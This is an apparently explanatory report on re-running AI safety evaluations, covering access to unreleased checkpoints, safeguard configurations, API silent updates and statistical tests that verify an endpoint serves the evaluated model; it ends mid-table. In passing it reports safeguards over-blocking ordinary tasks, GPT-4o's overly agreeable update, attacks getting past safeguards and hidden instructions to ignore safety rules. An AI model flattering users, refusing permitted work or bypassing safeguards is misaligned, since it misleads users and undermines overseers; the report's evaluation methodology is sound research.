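Bowen and colleagues then considered what would follow if society treated accuracy above 60 per cent as too dangerous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe enough to release even as open weights. OpenAI could perhaps offer o1 through an API but would have to guard its weights carefully. GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, although its chemistry knowledge was similar to o1's. With a limit of 80 per cent, all four might be acceptable, but GPT-4o's compliance would be a reason to worry about its more capable successors.

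The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o illustrates the point well, but the numbers are rough. A compliance rate of 10 to 15 per cent is four to six of the 39 requests, which is too few to rank the three more cautious models. The accuracy figures are also lower limits, because Bowen and colleagues had no access to helpful-only versions and had to question the released models. They criticised this lack of access and argued for better disclosure.

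A review of publications from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba found detailed comparisons of models with and without safeguards only in OpenAI's o1 system card. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version for weapons-related capability but didn't specify how often it refused. Google had reported only on models with safeguards. Practice has since improved in places. For example, Anthropic ran an influence-campaign test on both a helpful-only and a fully trained Claude Opus 5.

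Bowen and colleagues also argue that refusal tests are useful even when a developer can show that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Those tests may not be needed to justify releasing that model, but they show whether its safeguards would work on a more capable successor. Publishing both sets of results also helps outsiders a little, because they can at least try to rerun the post-mitigation test. If that result turns out to be wrong, they have reason to look harder at the pre-mitigation result, which they can't check.

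### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic's recent models show that a developer can have versions between the public product and a helpful-only one. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as with the 5.1 release. Only approved organisations can use Mythos.

Mythos has safeguards too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes them as more permissive than Fable's, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The previous release also had the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. A result for "the model" could therefore come from Fable, Mythos, a helpful-only variant or an early snapshot of any of them. Readers can tell which for some of the results that Anthropic and METR have published.

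| Evaluation | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Biology exercise with expert teams, 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
| METR's assessment of AI research skills, 5.2 | An early snapshot, through an API |
| Refusal of malicious coding and computer tasks, 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
| Influence campaigns, 5.1 | A helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, 5.1 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with separate scores |

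The biology exercise would be difficult to repeat with Fable. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the 5.2 card, participants had 16 hours to complete a task, and 13 of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, thought this would have been impossible without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those written with Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who tried the exercise with Fable might get less help because of its safeguards, so they couldn't conclude that Anthropic's figures were too high.

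Safeguards can also affect ordinary tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although the weights were identical. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. According to the same blog post, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of resistance to attack ran on the weaker fallback model that takes over when the safeguards intervene. Both results describe Fable as a product, so they don't belong in a study of its weights.

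Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that the safeguards on Fable 5 would intervene in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but a test made up of difficult security problems could trigger them far more often. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to establish that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

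Even professional evaluators can leave it unclear which configuration they mean. METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. METR had tested the older model as Mythos 5.1, so it may be using the two names interchangeably for the shared weights. But if it meant Fable with its safeguards on, the safeguards could account for part of the difference.

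### Four routes to an unreleased version

Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and have no product to sell. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with developers. Developers have also given them unusually sensitive material. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards worked and where they were weak.

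But a developer that grants access voluntarily can also withhold it. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that AISI had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations for the first time. The card for Mythos 5.2, two months later, has a section on AISI's tests. An institute that depends on voluntary access can't promise the public that it will test every important model, or that it will get the same version of each.

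METR, Apollo and SecureBio test models under agreements with developers. They specialise in particular risks and have tests that the developer may lack. They usually publish some account of what they found, so they are the most useful route for readers who will never have access themselves. The terms of an agreement can affect what is published. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. A few evaluators now work inside companies and have much wider access.

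**Vetted-access programmes.** Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in June 2026. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. This route is open to many more people than the first two, and it is available after release, when most reruns take place. It suits a university laboratory repeating a published biology test under conditions close to the original. But the programmes exist for beneficial work in two fields, so a student who only wants to check a refusal rate might not qualify. They also provide the finished Mythos, so they don't help someone who needs an early checkpoint or a helpful-only variant.

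Outsiders can ask the developer to run a test on any snapshot it has kept, which doesn't require the developer to give them access. Outsiders already rely on developers more than the term "external evaluation" suggests. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff, together with background knowledge of earlier models. METR's own tests were a small supplement. In another case, OpenAI confirmed to METR that the company's internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

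The outsider has to trust the developer to run the test properly and report every result, but can partly check this. The student could ask Heron's developer to send the 500 harmful requests to both the February 12 snapshot and `heron-0310`. The student would also send them to `heron-0310` through the API. If the two scores for `heron-0310` agree, after allowing for the API's filter, the developer probably ran the test correctly, which makes its score for the February snapshot more believable. The developer could still report one result honestly and the other dishonestly, but the check would catch many ordinary mistakes.

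### Three levels of access

The statement that an evaluator "had access" is vague. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time. At the lowest level, black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the responses. At the highest, white-box access, they can examine the calculations inside the model. Grey-box access is the level in between.

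| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries to the model, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions; its chain of thought; filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data; probabilities of each possible next word; control over how the model chooses words; the filters' responses | The model's internal activity; training with the evaluator's own objective; direct study of the filters |
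| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of the training data, brief statements about internal results | Detailed evaluation methods, settings used in deployment | Full internal reports, detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues put checkpoints and helpful-only versions, the most important items for rerunning a published test, in Level 1 because an evaluator needs only to query them. They regard Level 1 as the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice. Their reading of the Code goes beyond current practice in at least one respect, since none of the testing periods in the earlier table reaches 20 business days.

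Level 2 can make a rerun more precise. Suppose an early version of Heron answers a multiple-choice question correctly 70 per cent of the time. An evaluator who asks it 100 times could easily get 65 or 75 correct answers. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 70 per cent directly and avoid thousands of repeated questions, which matters when access lasts only a few days. The benefit is smaller for long tasks, where success depends on many steps.

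Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 achievable now and suggest it for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Level 3 is more speculative, because they found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so developers may have privately allowed more access.

The definitions of the levels have already begun to change. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the three levels but place the system prompt and the raw chain of thought in Level 2. A developer could therefore withhold a model's reasoning and still claim to have provided Level 1 access. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator should state the level and list what the evaluator will receive.

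None of the levels gives evaluators the right to return to a checkpoint after the testing period. Charnock and colleagues mention that independent replication needs stable access to the same model after newer ones replace it, but they designed the levels for evaluations before release. An evaluator with full Level 3 access in February could be unable to answer a question about the results in June.

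### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. The paper by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert came out of three workshops at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and consultations with experts. It lists seven risks:

- an adversary copies the model
- an adversary learns enough about its training to build a similar one
- an adversary alters the model
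- an adversary bypasses its safeguards
- someone exposes sensitive material by accident
- a thief uses an evaluator's login details
- an evaluator's access stays active after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues' example of accidental exposure is the closest to this subject. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, but the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta could not take it back. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their other examples have little to do with evaluators. These include login tokens that thieves stole from a sales chatbot and a contractor's folder that anyone could open. They show that such failures happen to technology companies, but not how often evaluators cause them. Google supported the project, and developers benefit when access looks risky, though this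 doesn't invalidate the list.

LLaMA's weights could leak because Meta had sent them to people outside the company. An evaluator who queries a checkpoint through an API never receives the weights and so can't leak them, but this kind of access still carries other risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Someone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words can work out details of its design, such as the size of some of its internal layers. People who test models for several companies may also unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another.

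Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and give each evaluator a temporary account with only the permissions that the test requires. It can also log what evaluators do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work in a supervised room at the company. Charnock and colleagues count the staff time all this takes as a separate burden. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate everything each time.

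These precautions seem adequate for most superseded checkpoints. If an old snapshot has refusal training and sits behind the same filters as the released model, it gives a user little that the released model doesn't. The developer still has to provide computers to run it and give up some secrecy about how training progressed. Early snapshots with serious faults, like the Opus 4 version that Apollo tested, need more care. The objection to giving access to helpful-only versions is much stronger, and it grows as models improve. Limiting those versions to a few closely supervised evaluators is reasonable, provided at least one is from outside the developer.

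Hurel and colleagues recommend time-limited access as a precaution and count an account that outlives its purpose as a risk. This precaution makes reruns harder, because people usually question a result months after publication, when the account has closed. The developer could resolve this by keeping the snapshot and opening a new temporary account for each approved rerun. The evaluator could then return to the same version without having ongoing access that a thief could exploit.

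### Keeping the test questions private

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions private. When they send questions to a model through an API, the developer can usually record them. If those questions later end up in training data, the next model may score higher because it was trained on them. Circulating questions about weapons can also be dangerous. These risks apply to any evaluation on the developer's computers and are greatest when the developer runs the test itself, because it then needs the answers or grading instructions too.

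The developer wants to keep the model private, and the evaluator wants to keep the test private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that effective outside evaluation requires privacy for both sides. Cryptography and secure hardware could eventually let evaluators run a private test on a private model and reveal only the result. Charnock and colleagues are interested in such tools but think they must become more efficient and easier to use before anyone can rely on them for large models.

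Simpler measures are available now. The developer can promise in writing not to keep the questions or train on them. This takes little effort and is probably effective against careless reuse, although the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer keeps the promise. Evaluators can also put a distinctive string of characters in their test files so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training data. They can also write new versions of the questions for each model, but this makes scores harder to compare over time.

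Another option is to reveal only part of the test. Suppose the student randomly splits a private 500-question test into two sets of 250, and the developer sees only one. A year later, the student sends both sets to Heron's successor. If it answers 80 per cent of the set the developer saw correctly and 70 per cent of the other, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the developer has probably trained on the questions it saw, perhaps unintentionally. The comparison works only once, because sending the second set through the API reveals it too. Evaluators who expect to test many models should therefore divide their questions into several sets and use up one at a time.

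## Recording what an API serves when models change behind the same name

Most outsiders will never get an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version, so they rerun what tests they can through the public API. The system behind an API name may change between the developer's test and the rerun, or during the rerun. Providers announce some of these changes, and users discover others. An evaluator who keeps a good record of each run can often work out later which system answered, or at least rule out some explanations for a strange result.

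### From a model name to an answer

Suppose the student sends a request to `heron` in June. Providers differ in the details, but the request goes through roughly these steps:

1. The API looks up which snapshot the name `heron` currently leads to.
2. A router picks a group of machines, depending on the region, how busy the service is and which processing speed the student pays for.
3. A filter checks the request and may block it or pass it to another model.
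4. The developer's software adds the system prompt, along with any tools or documents that the model can use.
5. The machines run the weights and calculate how likely each possible next word is.
6. The software picks a word according to settings such as the temperature, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.
7. Another filter may check the answer before the API returns it together with a model name.

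The developer can change any of these steps and keep the name. The least obvious changes happen in step 5. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gets 1000, because it rounds 1004 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1008 and rounds that up to 1010. New hardware or software may add numbers in a different order. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, can have a larger effect. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then continues from that word.

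OpenAI recorded several changes of this kind in its 2026 changelog. In February it made GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent faster by improving the software that runs it, and said the weights had not changed. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed an error in how they encoded images and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Results from a correctly run test of the models' image understanding on September 23 might therefore no longer apply.

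### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise about names

OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. For some models it offers both dated snapshots and an alias. In January 2026, it pointed `gpt-realtime-mini`, a voice model, to a newer snapshot and told customers that they could still use the old one as `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. Another alias, `chat-latest`, points to a model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI announced new versions behind it on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026, without giving them dated names. An evaluator who used `chat-latest` in July therefore can't request the July version again by name.

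Anthropic has the clearest rule of the three companies, because each of its recent model names is pinned to one snapshot and an updated version gets a new name. Some older models still have aliases, which Anthropic said in 2025 typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. During that week, the exact date of a test might not be enough to identify which snapshot was tested. Anthropic tells customers that if a pinned model starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an update to the infrastructure around it.

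Google has four kinds of name in its Gemini API.

| Kind of name | Example | What Google promises |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | `gemini-3.6-flash` | A specific model, which "usually" doesn't change |
| Preview | `gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025` | At least two weeks' notice of deprecation |
| Latest | `gemini-flash-latest` | The newest release, with two weeks' notice by email of breaking changes |
| Experimental | None given | No stability, and availability may change |

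Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated the model and began sending its requests to `gemini-3.8-flash`. It did the same with `gemini-3.5-flash`, whose requests now go to `gemini-3.6-flash`. An old test script that uses either deprecated name will still run, but its results will come from the replacement model.

When a model is retired, an error message would be more useful to an evaluator than having the request rerouted to another model. Anthropic says requests to retired Claude models fail, and Google typically returns an error for retired models on its cloud platform. Providers that reroute have a reason to, since it keeps businesses' software working and the developers can usually tolerate a slightly different model. But someone checking a published result needs the model that was originally tested.

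### Ten releases under the name deepseek-chat

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the API name `deepseek-chat` for one model after another. *Silent Updates* counts ten documented releases in nineteen months, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* gives their dates.

| From | Model behind `deepseek-chat` |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0517 |
| June 28, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2-0628 |
| September 5, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5 |
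| December 10, 2024 | DeepSeek-V2.5-1210 |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| March 24, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| August 21, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| September 22, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus |
| September 29, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

In April 2026 DeepSeek moved the name once more, to V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue it on July 24.

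Some of these releases differed a great deal. The update of March 24, 2025, for example, raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. A paper that reports testing `deepseek-chat` "in 2025" could be about any of six models. Giving the month as September 2025 narrows the possibilities to three, and an exact date normally narrows them to one.

An exact date is enough here because DeepSeek published the changes. These releases aren't silent updates, which are changes in a served model's behavior that the provider doesn't disclose and tie to a named version and date. The log's entry for January 20, 2025 introduces the model DeepSeek-R1 under the name `deepseek-reasoner` but then gives that name as the way to access DeepSeek-V3, which is presumably a mistake.

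DeepSeek's newer names include version numbers, but the models behind them have changed too. `deepseek-v4-flash` pointed to three models in less than five months. The first was a preview model, released under that name in April 2026. On July 31 DeepSeek replaced it with a version that had the same architecture and size but had repeated the later stages of training. On September 10 DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed the name to V4.1 Flash, so the version number in the name no longer matched the model.

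The replacement name, `deepseek-flash`, has no version number. On October 17 DeepSeek updated the model behind it, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, rose from 36.8 to 42.6.

### GPT-4o, and an argument about GPT-4

When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly agreeable, users had no such log entry to consult. Anyone who tested the model's personality that month and recorded the date of each test can at least exclude the results from the few days between the update and its rollback.

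Even recording the date may not identify the model, because providers often introduce a change to some users first. Ristea and Mavroudis list gradual rollouts, experiments on groups of users, and differences between countries and accounts as ordinary reasons why two people can reach different systems under one name. The model behind a chat app is especially hard to identify. None of the seven developers in *Silent Updates* that run both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used, and only Mistral listed chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. OpenAI now announces some changes made under the same model name. For example, its release notes record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026.

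It can also be hard to say what a change means. In July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to confirm it. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version of GPT-4 was right 97.6 per cent of the time and the June version 2.4 per cent.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The lower score therefore reflected a change in the model's usual guess, not a loss of mathematical ability. The study's programming test had a similar weakness, because it checked whether the model's code would run exactly as returned. The June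 version often put formatting marks around its code, which made even correct code fail.

The objection only partly undermines the study. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 numbers that were not prime to the test and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84 to 51 per cent. Their original claim was that behaviour had changed, which nobody disputed. A business whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have had a problem in June, whatever the model was capable of. OpenAI still served both versions under dated names, so critics could advance the argument by putting new questions to each. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with the GPT-4o of late April 2025 after the company rolled it back.

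### What OpenAI's fingerprint field can identify

OpenAI once offered customers a way to notice configuration changes. Some API responses include a field called `system_fingerprint`, a short code such as `fp_772e8125bb`. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) explains that the code represents the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings on OpenAI's side. Customers could also choose a seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices when picking words. If two requests had the same seed, other request settings and fingerprint, the answers would mostly be identical. OpenAI expected its own updates to change the fingerprint perhaps a few times a year.

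An example in the guide gives an idea of what "mostly" meant. OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with the same seed and a temperature of zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but only two of the texts were identical. A later guide, OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, says that answers may differ if the fingerprint differs.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint field could serve as an identifier. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent 69,600 requests to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 to each, in batches of 100. Every request used the same prompt, the same seed and a temperature of zero, and came from one account at one US IP address. They deliberately varied only the time, so any change in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

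| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 18.8% | 37 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 14.8% | 77 |
| `gpt-4o` (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 10.2% | 129 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 8.4% | 163 |
| `gpt-4.1` (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

The field clearly fails as an identifier. Suppose an evaluator picks two responses at random from the two months, both from the same model name. If *p*ₖ is the share of responses with fingerprint *k*, the chance that the two fingerprints match is

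Σ *p*ₖ² ≤ *p*_max,

where *p*_max is the share of the commonest fingerprint. For the steadiest name, `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, the chance is at most 18.8 per cent, and for `gpt-4.1` it is at most 7.2 per cent. An evaluator who treated every mismatch as a sign of a new model would raise a false alarm most of the time.

The fingerprint can change even when the weights don't, because it also covers infrastructure and settings. A large provider presumably runs the same weights on many groups of machines that differ slightly. If every fingerprint meant new weights, OpenAI would have put 163 versions behind `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in 61 days, or nearly three a day, despite promising to keep that snapshot fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis treat the variation as noise that any test for a changed model has to tolerate. Counting fingerprints also doesn't show whether the model's answers changed when the fingerprint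 did.

The overlaps between names suggest that the fingerprints carry some information about the model. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation said the alias pointed to. `gpt-4.1` shared 156 of its 223 with its dated snapshot. The other 67 might be rare fingerprints that the snapshot's sample missed, or come from machines that serve only the alias. The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared none with any other name. A single fingerprint therefore identifies very little, but a long series could help show which snapshot an alias points to.

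The study used only one prompt, one account and one location, so a wider survey would probably have found more fingerprints. Evaluators are also losing access to the fingerprint field. OpenAI has deprecated it and left it out of its newer Responses API, the only route for testing GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI also doesn't let customers set Astra's temperature, so evaluators can't follow Ristea and Mavroudis in requesting the most predictable answers.

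### The same model from another host

Cloud companies and specialised hosts also serve these models, and their copies can differ from the developer's in several ways.

For example, a student who tested refusals on Microsoft's Azure service might count blocks by its default content filter as the model's own refusals. Azure labels its filtering. A sample response in Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* includes separate filter results for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, for both the prompt and the answer. Anyone who saves these labels can separate the two kinds of refusal afterwards.

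Hosts usually don't disclose the numerical precision at which they serve a model. They have a strong incentive to lower it by quantizing the model, because 120 billion weights take up about 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only about 60 at four bits. Of the seven hosts in *Silent Updates*, only Together AI disclosed the precision of individual models. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Quantization may not noticeably affect the results of a particular test, but an evaluator who doesn't know the precision can't easily check.

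*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports small experiments in which behaviour varied between hosted versions of DeepSeek V3, between languages within one deployment, and over 30 days of repeated tests. The cause remained unclear.

The same snapshot can have different names on different platforms. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is called `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon Bedrock, where some newer models need a prefix such as `us.` or `global.` that affects where Amazon processes the request. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* said in 2025 that models with the same snapshot date were identical on every platform. This helps with matching weights but doesn't cover filters that a host adds. Groq automatically redirects requests for some older Llama models to newer variants.

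Replicate does much better than the others, and better than the developers. It keeps old versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator who noted the hash can later query an identical copy. Replicate can't do this for a model whose developer never shares the weights, but it shows that a commercial service can keep exact versions available.

### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Even an evaluator who can reach the right system may not have permission to test it. *Silent Updates* found that six of nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products. Together AI is the one host that discloses precision, but it prohibits "competitive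 analysis or benchmarking".

The total of six is a cautious count. A student who measures Heron's refusal rate is not building a competitor, so a clause about competing products probably wouldn't apply. But the provider interprets its own terms and can close an account without going to court. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and news reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that providers sometimes enforce these clauses, but because OpenAI is a competitor, it is weak evidence of how a provider would treat a university.

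Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, evaluators might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a fixed period. It would be better to let evaluators give notice after they have collected their data, because a provider that learned of a test in advance could give the evaluator's account special treatment.

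### A record for each run

Evaluators can save most of what they will need if someone later questions a result, even though they can't make a provider keep a configuration fixed.

| What to keep | What it can help establish later |
|---|---|
| The exact model name in the request and in the response | Whether the name was pinned or an alias, and sometimes whether the provider rerouted it |
| The date and time of every request, in UTC | Which release an alias led to, if the provider publishes dated changes |
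| The host, type of API, region and processing speed | Whether a second run took the same route |
| The system prompt and all settings, including defaults | Whether two runs used the same method |
| Every full request and response, with errors and filter labels | Whether the grading was right, and whether a filter or the model refused |
| Any fingerprint the API returns | Little from one response, more from a long series |
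| Answers to a few fixed prompts at the start and end of the run | Whether behaviour shifted noticeably during the run |
| The hash and precision, for open weights | Which weights the evaluator should use for an exact rerun |
| Copies of the model page, changelog and terms | What the provider promised and permitted at the time |

Default settings are easy to forget. GPT-5 used a medium level of reasoning unless the customer chose another, but OpenAI changed the default to none for GPT-5.1. An evaluator who left the setting blank for both models would have compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it.

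Full responses take up more space than scores, but they are probably the most valuable item on the list. In the argument about GPT-4, anyone who read a few dozen responses would have noticed that the model was giving the same answer almost every time, which they could not have seen from a table of scores. Evaluators who work with dangerous prompts can keep the responses private and publish the rest of the record.

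It helps to choose fixed prompts close to the subject of the evaluation and to send each one many times, since a single changed answer doesn't prove that the model changed. Researchers can then use statistical tests to check whether the answers have changed by more than chance would explain.

The student's rerun shows why such a record is useful. The log records the name `heron`, a date in June and 30 of the 500 requests as blocked by the filter. The other 470 reached the model, which refused 375, or 80 per cent. Since the developer's changelog mentions an update to `heron` in May, the student sends the same requests to `heron-0310`. The filter blocks the same 30, and the older snapshot refuses 428 of the rest, or 91 per cent. That is close to the 92 per cent on the system card, so the card was probably right and the May snapshot refuses less often. The student can now ask the developer why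 refusals fell.

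## Verifying that an endpoint runs the evaluated model

The student's conclusion assumes that `heron-0310` still leads to the snapshot the developer tested in March. So far the evidence is the developer's promise and a refusal rate one point below the card's. The refusal rate is weak evidence because, with about 500 requests to each version, a comparison would usually catch only a gap of five points or more. A compressed copy of Heron that refused 90 per cent of the requests would probably pass for the original.

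Better evidence can come from the endpoint, the address at which an API serves a model. Without the provider's help, an outsider can compare the endpoint's answers with those the snapshot gave earlier. Other methods give stronger evidence, but they require the provider to publish something about the weights or change how it runs them.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's answers vary, so the tester collects many from each version and asks whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same one. This is a two-sample test. In its simplest form, the tester repeats one question and counts the answers. Suppose the March snapshot answers "yes" to some question 60 per cent of the time, and the version now behind the name does so 50 per cent of the time. The tester accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real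 difference (the power). The number of answers needed from each version is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to the chosen significance and power. Here

n = (1.96 × 0.704 + 0.84 × 0.700)² / 0.1² ≈ 387,

or about 390 answers from each endpoint. If the gap were five points instead of ten, the tester would need about 1,560.

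Counting one-word answers wastes most of what a model can reveal. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages instead. For each prompt, they measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets, and calculate a distance:

D = (similarity within set 1) + (similarity within set 2) − 2 × (similarity between the sets).

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). In the "yes" example, two March answers agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two current answers agree with probability 0.50, as do a March answer and a current one. The distance is therefore 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, whereas the distance between two samples from the same model would average zero. To check whether a measured distance could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers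 between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the measured one, the two versions probably differ.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models from Mistral and Meta. They prompted each version with 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages and collected about ten continuations per prompt. The test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against a mix of quantized and watermarked versions (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was much weaker when the only change was to 16-bit numbers. It could also detect brief extra training, even when the training used computer code rather than text like the Wikipedia prompts.

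In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing" (Gao, Liang and Guestrin) audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each. Eleven, including all of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. On prompts drawn from Wikipedia, the answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Liang disclosed that he is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Anyone can run the same test on current endpoints because Meta's weights are public.

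### Cheaper and less conspicuous tests

A dishonest provider could notice when someone sends the same prompt ten times, since few ordinary customers do, and pass those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the API only once. The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations and gets one answer to each from the API. The tester then generates 100 answers to each prompt with their own copy of the model, and scores every answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to that copy.

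If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of the copy's 100 answers, so about ten of the 100 prompts should produce an API answer in the top tenth. If forty do, the API is almost certainly serving something different.

Zhu and colleagues also considered providers that substitute another version for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three small models, but at most 0.13 for 8-bit copies. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of at least 0.86. The test needs a local copy of the model, so the student can't use it on Heron.

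A tester can learn more from each request if the API returns token probabilities, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times. They average each token's log probability, repeat the process later, and compare the averages. The shuffling procedure again tests whether the difference could be due to chance.

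The study tested three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models, made by training the models briefly, deleting weights or adding noise. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on one test an hour at the price of GPT-4.1.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
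|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
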